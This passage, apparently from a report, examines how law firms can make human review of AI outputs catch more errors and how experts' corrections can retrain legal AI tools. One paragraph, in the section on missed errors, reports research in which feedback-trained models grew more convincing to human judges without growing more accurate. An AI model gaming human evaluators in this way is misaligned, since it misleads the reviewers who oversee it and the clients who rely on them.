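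People were right about 60% of the time under all three arrangements. They agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, which is not a significant difference. The chart lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100.

Daish and colleagues report that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a person's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI's recommendation, and 11 with the chart as well. However, each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and the gap tends to be larger when it is based on fewer decisions. Someone with no racial bias who was right 60% of the time would have an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal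 numbers of decisions wouldn't matter, but these figures suggest they could account for most of the improvement.

### Highlighting

An AI tool can highlight relevant passages for a reviewer to read in the original, or write a summary that she then has to check. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They asked 206 law students to find information in legal complaints and judge how good the complaints were. The students saw AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both, or neither.

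Highlighting made the students about 30% faster, with no measured loss of quality. The summary made no difference to speed or quality. Students with both were faster than students with neither, but slower than those with only highlighting, perhaps because they had more to read. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, but the poor result for summaries makes it less likely that they were just promoting its products.

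An earlier study more closely resembled a review checkpoint. In 2021, Milda Norkute and colleagues timed two legally trained specialists as they checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut the time per complaint from 148 seconds to 83, but highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary didn't save time. The specialists also said the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more, which would be a problem if the summaries were wrong.

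Neither study measured how many planted errors people caught. Highlighting could lower the catch rate if the evidence of an error is in a passage the AI didn't highlight. In the bicycle lamp's claim chart, for example, the tool quoted paragraph 31, but paragraph 22 showed that the match was false.

If a reviewer needs seven minutes for a document that used to take ten, the firm can let her spend the other three looking through the unmarked text. If it gives her more documents instead, she will have no more time to check each one than before and may read only the highlights.

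### Training people on the tool's mistakes

Letting reviewers experience a tool's mistakes probably works better than telling them it makes mistakes, though telling them takes little effort. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. For some of these people, the aid sometimes failed during training. They later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice, but still not all of it.

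A law firm could copy this by giving new reviewers a set of old AI drafts with known errors. Someone has to prepare the drafts and replace them when the tool changes, because a reviewer who has learned to look for invented cases may not notice when a new tool misdescribes real ones.

The evidence for teaching people how to question a chatbot is weaker. Recchia and colleagues taught everyone in their first experiment to ask for specific facts, put each possible answer to the chatbot separately, and request its reasoning. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer after the chatbot had originally given a wrong one. In 40 of these, they noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. Contradictions will become harder to catch as models become more consistent, and consistent answers can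 still be wrong.

The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan also included training, but its results don't show whether the training helped judges catch errors. Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year classes because he thinks students need to learn to question an argument before they can question one made by AI. He says there is no data yet on how AI use affects lawyers' skills in the long run.

### Planted errors, feedback and pay

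Seeded errors can also teach a reviewer if she learns immediately which ones she missed. If 1% of the 200 citations she checks each week are wrong, she encounters only two real errors and may never hear about any she overlooks. Six seeded errors a week would give her six more chances to learn and take half an hour to check, at five minutes each.

The best test of this idea is in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which gave people logic puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give wrong answers to about half of the puzzles. In their first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when it was set to give right answers, but only 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it and got a wrong answer followed that answer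 four times out of five.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer without thinking it through. Access to the chatbot also made people about 12 percentage points more confident, even though the chatbot made errors. Asking a reviewer whether she is sure is therefore a weak check.

In another experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other half rejected 20%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were not just trusting it less. A firm would want both improvements in its reviewers, but these participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

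People who received pay and constant feedback also became better at puzzles in general. Even so, they solved only 46% of puzzles when the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, compared with 64% without the chatbot.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, because the same people received both. Other evidence suggests that money alone may not be enough. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, offering a £6 bonus had no significant effect, although the bonus depended on whether an AI could learn from the person's questions, not on the person's own answers. In their second experiment, some freelancers earned $15 for every right answer, but their own research still made them more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

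A bonus for every error flagged will encourage reviewers to flag good citations too. A firm using bonuses should base them on both planted errors and outputs it knows are correct, and deduct for missed errors and false flags. Feedback without a bonus is simpler and may provide most of the benefit.

Feedback may also work more slowly in a law firm than it did in the experiment. Someone who uses a chatbot that is wrong half the time quickly learns to be careful, but users of a legal tool that is wrong once in 50 outputs see far fewer errors to learn from.

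### More time

Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure on 485 people, giving some 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they liked. The limit reduced accuracy from 47% to 33% on puzzles without the chatbot, and from 52% to 39% on puzzles with it. Some of that drop came from people running out of time, because the researchers counted missing answers as wrong.

Surprisingly, the time limit didn't make people noticeably more willing to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed 72% of them with the limit and 75% without it. More time would therefore help reviewers who use it to read the sources, but it won't make people check if they weren't going to. Extra lawyer time is also one of the most expensive remedies, so a firm should first find out whether its reviewers run out of time or just stop checking.

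### Hiding the first reviewer's decision

A second reviewer can't defer to a colleague's approval if the firm hides it from her. Daish and colleagues summarise research in which groups made more accurate decisions than individuals, but close-knit groups sometimes put agreement ahead of accuracy. Two lawyers in the same small team, one senior to the other, seem especially likely to do this.

To limit the cost, a firm can reserve these independent second reviews for the most important filings and a random sample of the rest.

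A firm that already uses second reviewers could test this by planting errors in approved briefs, hiding the approval from a random half of the second reviewers, and comparing how many errors each half catches. The test would need about 190 planted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 50% to 70%. A large firm could run it over a few months, and several small firms could pool their results.

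### Which remedies have evidence from legal work

For most of these remedies, the trials with law students in Los Angeles and Minnesota and the one by Nielsen and colleagues didn't compare reviewers with and without the remedy. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues included legal questions, but most of the people answering them weren't lawyers.

| Remedy | Evidence from legal tasks | Evidence from other tasks | Main cost |
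|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the AI's | Non-specialists still moved towards wrong answers | Fewer wrong suggestions followed, but sometimes fewer right ones too | Good outputs rejected |
| Arguments for both sides | Some help to non-specialists when the AI was wrong, no clear gain overall | Same experiment, with medical and language questions | Twice the reading |
| Explanations | No gain in accuracy in simulated parole decisions | Useful when they make checking easier | Can make wrong advice more persuasive |
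| Highlighted passages | Law students 30% faster, catch rate not measured | Mixed | Unmarked text overlooked |
| Training on the tool's failures | Not compared in the three law student trials | More checking in a simulated industrial process | Examples go out of date |
| Planted errors with feedback and pay | Not compared in the three law student trials | Rejection of wrong answers rose from 20% to 42% | Preparing and removing the errors |
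| More time | Not compared in the three law student trials | Better accuracy, similar deference to the AI | Lawyers' hours |
| Hidden first decision | Not compared in the three law student trials | Groups often more accurate, but can favour agreement | A second full review |

The clearest result from legal work is about how highlighting affects review speed. Planting errors and giving reviewers feedback has the best result for catching mistakes, though the test used puzzles rather than legal work. A firm could sensibly use both methods and plant some of the errors in passages the tool doesn't highlight. If reviewers miss those more often than planted errors in highlighted passages, the highlighting is causing them to overlook mistakes.

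## Feeding experts' corrections back into the model

When a patent attorney deletes a false match from a claim chart, such as a microphone matched to a pitch sensor that measures slope, she corrects only that chart. The tool hasn't changed and may make the same mistake again. Her firm can use the correction to change the tool, but her accuracy then matters more, because the tool may repeat her mistakes in work for every client.

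### From a correction to training data

The process is a loop:

1. The gate's log stores a correction record for each output.
2. Someone separates corrections of errors from changes of style and changes that one client wanted.
3. A second expert decides disputed cases.
4. The firm turns the records into labels, preferred answers or test cases.
5. It changes the model, its instructions or the documents it searches.
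6. It tests the new version on a fixed set of questions that experts have answered, then releases it or goes back to the old one.

The sorting in step 2 matters because a log records every edit the same way. Suppose the lawyer in the dismissal case makes three changes to an AI draft. She corrects a sentence about a court that refused to extend the deadline, replaces "prior to" with "before", and deletes an attack on a manager's honesty because her client still hopes to get the job back. Only the first change corrects an error. A model trained on all three might leave out criticism of managers even when a client wants it included.

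Experts also agree less about style than about accuracy. For *PatRe*, three doctoral students trained in intellectual property scored 100 examiners' decisions and 100 replies, all written by AI, without knowing which model had written each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their scores correlated at 0.61 for accuracy but only 0.47 for language style. A model trained on one partner's edits would therefore pick up much of that partner's taste. Reviewers can separate most corrections of errors from changes of style themselves if they choose a reason from a short list when they save a change.

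A correlation of 0.61 for accuracy isn't high either, so some corrections need a second expert, who should answer before seeing the first one's decision. Two good attorneys may disagree about whether an old patent for a lamp that "adapts to its surroundings" discloses a sensor for oncoming riders. If they still disagree after discussing it, the firm should leave the record out of the training data, but can keep it as an example of a question to send to a person.

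The firm can use the corrected claim chart as training data. "Pitch sensor 14: no match" is a label, which suits a model that sorts or ranks. The tool's explanation and the attorney's rewrite form a pair, which can train a drafting model to favor the better answer. But the pair doesn't show which change made the answer better. If the attorney also shortened five sentences, the model may mainly learn to write short sentences.

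The chart could instead become a test case for every later version of the tool. The firm would then have to keep it, and other records from the same client's matter, out of the training data. Otherwise the model could pass the test by reproducing what was in its training data.

### Changing the prompt, the search or the model

Retraining is often the wrong response to a correction, because cheaper changes may work as well.

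| What the firm changes | When it suits | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A few repeated mistakes that a sentence can prevent | "Check whether a federal agency is a party before stating an appeal deadline" | Long lists of instructions can conflict |
| Documents the tool searches | Missing or outdated sources | Adding translated Japanese patent applications | No help if the model misreads what it finds |
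| The model, by retraining | Many consistent corrections on a stable task | Assigning patents to technical classes | Slow, and hard to undo in part |

If reviewers correct 60 of 1,000 outputs, and the corrections fall evenly into 20 types, the firm has three examples of each type. That is enough to write an instruction but probably far too few to retrain a model.

Retraining is also a poor way to teach a model new facts, such as last month's decisions. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues trained a language model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts that were new to it. The model learned those facts slowly, and as it learned them it became more likely to hallucinate about facts it had learned earlier. Newer models may have less of this problem, but a firm can correct a searchable database in minutes, and many firms rent a model that they can't retrain.

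### How missed errors corrupt the records

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60. The log shows an error rate of 6% when the real rate is 10%. Reviewers have also confirmed the other 940 outputs, 40 of which (4.3%) are wrong. If the firm retrains the model on the log, those 40 errors will be used as correct examples.

A model can tolerate many false labels if they are random. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their model still recognised more than 90% of digits. Random mistakes largely cancel out, but the errors that reviewers miss are not random, because they all look right.

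Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are invented cases, of which reviewers catch 45, and 50 are misdescribed cases, of which they catch 15. The training data then contain 35 misdescriptions that a lawyer approved and only 15 that a lawyer corrected. After retraining, the model might invent only 5 cases per 1,000 outputs but misdescribe 57. At the same catch rates, about 40 errors would still escape review, but the logged error rate would fall from 6% to about 2%, so the firm would think the retraining had been a great success.

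Misdescriptions could also fall, say from 50 to 35, and then only about 25 errors would escape. So retraining on flawed records can still be worthwhile, but the firm can't tell from the log which of the two happened and needs seeded errors or an independent check to find out.

An experiment suggests a serious possibility that training a model on human feedback will make it more convincing without making it more accurate. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The models got no better at the tasks, but people's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

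Reviewers also create false labels when they change outputs that were right. If they wrongly change 3% of the 900 right outputs, 27 of their 87 changes (31%) are wrong. Approvals are much more reliable in this example, so a second expert with limited time should start with the changes. She will find many of the 27 bad corrections but none of the 40 missed errors, because those are among the approvals.

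### Outputs that nobody reviewed

If a firm reviews only the outputs that its software scores as risky, it gets no corrections for the rest. The earlier contract tool with good risk scores sent 200 of its 1,000 answers to a reviewer. Those 200 included 40 errors, and the other 800 included 10. Nobody has seen those 10, which would be especially useful for retraining because the tool wrongly scored them as low risk.

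In a patent search, an examiner who opens only the highest-ranked documents never labels a Japanese headlamp application ranked 400th. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. One of their examples was bail, where nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Training the search tool on the examiner's choices could push documents with unfamiliar wording even further down.

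The remedy is to draw a random sample of the unreviewed outputs and have someone answer the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. If the firm samples 200 of the 800 answers, each sampled answer should count four times in any estimate. Three errors in the sample would suggest about 12 among the 800, though the true number could be anywhere from about 4 to 35.

Three errors are too few to retrain a model, so the sample is more useful as a check on the rest of the records. It takes longer per item than ordinary review because the reviewer has to find each answer herself. The firm can offset some of the extra time by using half of the answers in its fixed test set.

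### Testing the new version

The test set shouldn't come straight from the log. If the firm tests a new tool on the 1,000 outputs described above and treats the reviewers' decisions as the right answers, a perfect tool will score 96%, because its answers won't match the 40 false labels. A tool that fixes only the 60 errors reviewers caught and repeats the other 40 will score 100%.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply when it is tested on labels from independent experts. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation from Academic Research* (2025) describes a model that decides whether a patent concerns AI. It correctly classified 97.5% of the 100,000 patents in its original test set, but only 90.8% of a separate 6,000 that six experts had labelled. The model missed fewer than 1% of the AI patents in the experts' set, so at least nine in ten of its errors in that set were patents it wrongly classified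 as AI.

A firm also has to compare the old and new versions question by question. Suppose the old version gets 360 of 400 test questions right and the new one gets 368. The new version may have fixed 20 answers and broken 12. Tossing a fair coin 32 times would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the gain could be luck.

Someone should read the 12 new mistakes before release, since the harm from one invented case in a court filing can outweigh the benefit of several slightly better summaries. If the firm releases the new version, it can start with one team. It should keep the old model, prompt and document collection together so that it can switch back the same day.

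### Learning to defer

Firms can also use correction records to train software that decides which cases to pass to a person. A routing threshold depends on how likely the tool is to be wrong. Software that learns to defer also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be right, and passes on a case when

*P*(reviewer right) − cost of review > *P*(tool right)

with the cost converted to the same scale. Suppose the tool has a 70% chance of answering a deadline question correctly and an employment lawyer has a 90% chance. If her time costs the equivalent of 5 percentage points, the software should pass the question to her. If the tool has an 80% chance of reading the rent correctly from a badly scanned lease, and she has a 78% chance, it shouldn't. A rule that sent her everything below 85% would send both.

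David Madras and colleagues tested this approach in 2018 with simulated decision-makers and found that it could make the combined decisions more accurate. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a training method that provably reaches the best rule with enough data. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues applied a deferral system to past British breast scans. Compared with the usual reading by two doctors, it reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. But the doctors' readings already existed, so the study couldn't show how doctors would behave if they received only the harder scans.

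Learning to defer works in a law firm only if someone other than the reviewer supplies the right answers. If the firm treats her decisions as correct, she will appear to be right every time, and the software will send her nearly everything. The blind sample avoids this problem. Learning to defer suits internal sorting better than court filings, because whoever signs a filing must check every citation, however confident the software is.

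### The US patent office's classifier

The US patent office has tried something close to the full feedback loop. Its technical classification scheme has more than 260,000 symbols, according to a presentation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. An application's symbols are labeled if they cover what the applicant claims. The office uses these labels to choose an examiner and decide how much time the examiner gets.

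In *Artificial intelligence (AI) for patents*, Matthew Such (2020), an official at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), described a plan to improve the office's models with feedback from examiners and classification experts. In December 2020 the office began using AI to assign the claim labels on some new applications. Such explained in *Patents artificial intelligence tools* (2021) that staff checked a limited sample soon afterwards, and examiners could challenge labels later. By March 2022 the tool covered all new applications for ordinary patents, according to a USPTO presentation.

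An examiner's challenge went to a supervisor, who decided it and could consult a classification specialist. But the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023) found that examiners' explanatory comments were inadequate and recommended software controls to make sure that people enter comments. A challenge could also send the application to a different examiner, so some examiners may have had reasons to challenge a correct label.

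Human labels weren't a reliable standard either. From March 2021 to December 2022, the two contractors that classified new applications had average error rates of 19% and 27%, well above their contractual limit of 10%. The office accepted their work to avoid delaying examination. A model trained on such labels could learn many of these errors unless someone corrected them first.

The office had also wanted its tool to assign all of an application's symbols. The inspector general's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) reports that the office halted that rollout because of performance, technical and maintenance problems, and hired a contractor in October 2022 to improve the system. The auditors found that the office had set no specific, measurable objectives for the tool, which makes it hard to know whether examiners' corrections improved it.

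Expert judgements also shape the office's search tools. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), Google trains the models behind Similarity Search on experts' ratings of how similar patents are. MeriTalk's *USPTO Utilizing AI to Enhance Patent Examinations* reports that an earlier search prototype captured feedback automatically. Automatic capture produces far more data than asking examiners for comments, but the data have the selective labels problem if they include only the documents that examiners open.

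### Other attempts to learn from experts

*InstructPatentGPT* (2024) uses the patent process as a source of feedback. Examiners grant or reject each claim, or applicants abandon it, and the project explores whether a model trained on these outcomes can write text that is more likely to get a patent. The data are plentiful and free, but a grant is a doubtful measure of quality. Examiners will readily allow a claim so narrow that no competitor would infringe it, and they may also allow a broad one because they missed relevant prior art.

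Lawyers' preferences have a similar weakness, because a lawyer can prefer an answer without having read the cases it cites. In 2024 OpenAI reported that, 97% of the time, lawyers at ten large firms preferred answers from a model customised on case law for Harvey, a legal AI company, to answers from GPT-4. The customised model had a great deal of additional case law to learn from, so the result doesn't isolate the value of lawyers' feedback.

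These patent and legal projects offer little evidence on the question that matters most to a firm, which is whether training on experts' corrections improves a model. None of them compares the same model before and after that training, using questions that other experts answered independently. Continuous active learning has a much better record in document review, but there the lawyers' labels train a model to rank documents for one lawsuit, not to draft or advise.

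### Confidentiality and client consent

A correction record usually contains a client's information. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters such information into a "self-learning" tool, one that trains on what users enter, because the information could later appear in answers to other people. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. According to a guide from the IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, the opinion requires the lawyer to explain why she is using the tool, what kinds of information it will disclose, and how others might use that information against the client.

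Keeping the tool inside the firm reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If the firm also represents a rival lamp company, a model trained on the first client's corrections could suggest the pitch sensor to the rival's attorney. Deleting names from the corrections wouldn't help, because the invention itself is confidential.

State rules may differ from the opinion. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that Florida's bar recommends getting the client's consent before using an outside AI program if this would disclose confidential information. The Illinois guide accepts that consent is sometimes infeasible and encourages lawyers to rely on business-grade safeguards in those cases. Relying on safeguards without consent seems reasonable when the tool is used on the client's own case. It is harder to defend for training, which is optional and mainly benefits the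 firm and its other clients.

Clients may also change their minds. A firm can quickly delete a record from a searchable collection, but it may have to retrain a model from an earlier version to remove the record's influence. It therefore needs a list of which clients' records went into each version.

Corrections also raise a privilege problem, because the reviewer's reasons may reveal legal advice or strategy, and sharing privileged material with an outsider can end the protection. US lawyers can generally share it with a supplier who helps them represent the client and keeps it confidential. But it would be hard to argue that a vendor is helping the client when it uses the lawyer's corrections to improve a product for other customers.

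### When the law changes

A reviewer's correction can become wrong when the rules change. Until November 2025, the US patent office used the Pannu factors to assess one person's work with an AI system. A reviewer who added them to an AI-drafted memo in 2024 was correcting an error, but a model trained on her edit would now be wrong to apply them.

Each correction record needs a date, a jurisdiction and the authority behind the correction, so that when a rule changes the firm can find every record that depends on it. The firm may need to keep those records, because an old rule may still govern events that happened while it was in force. Items in the fixed test set need the same details and the same review when a rule changes, or the test will mark answers that are correct under current law as wrong.

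Updating old labels can take a lot of work. When the patent classification scheme changes, contractors move existing documents to the new symbols. The 2023 audit found that the four contractors' average error rates ranged from 11.9% to 28.2%. On a third of the projects, the office had to reject and recheck work at least five times.

### Who owns the corrections?

Copyright can protect expert annotations even when they describe public law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on how the start-up ROSS had obtained its training data. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It hired a company to produce about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages that the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

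The drafters based many of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. The "great" passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS was therefore training its tool partly on the work of a competitor's editors, who had already matched points of law to supporting passages.

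On 29 September 2026 the appeals court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. The ruling covered 2,243 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. ROSS had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. This was the first US appeals ruling on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

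The originality question is closer than the result suggests. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's own language, and there are a limited number of ways to state a rule accurately. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression if there is hardly any other way to express the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got this doctrine wrong. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* recounts that the trial judge had also changed his mind, after largely refusing in 2023 to decide the case without a trial.

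ROSS asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the three judges had "asked the wrong question" throughout (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December, and ROSS now plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The Third Circuit stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in generative AI disputes too (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

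A firm that trains an internal tool on its own lawyers' corrections is in a much safer position than ROSS was. It still runs a risk if a reviewer pastes a Westlaw headnote into the box for her reasons and the firm later trains on it or sells the tool. She can avoid this by quoting the opinion itself, which has no copyright.

The firm also has to own what its reviewers write. US employers usually own the copyright in what employees write for their jobs, but freelance reviewers usually keep theirs unless they sign it over in writing. A bare "accept" or "reject" is probably too slight to qualify for copyright. The detailed reasons that are most useful for retraining are also the most likely to qualify, so the firm should settle ownership before a freelancer starts work.
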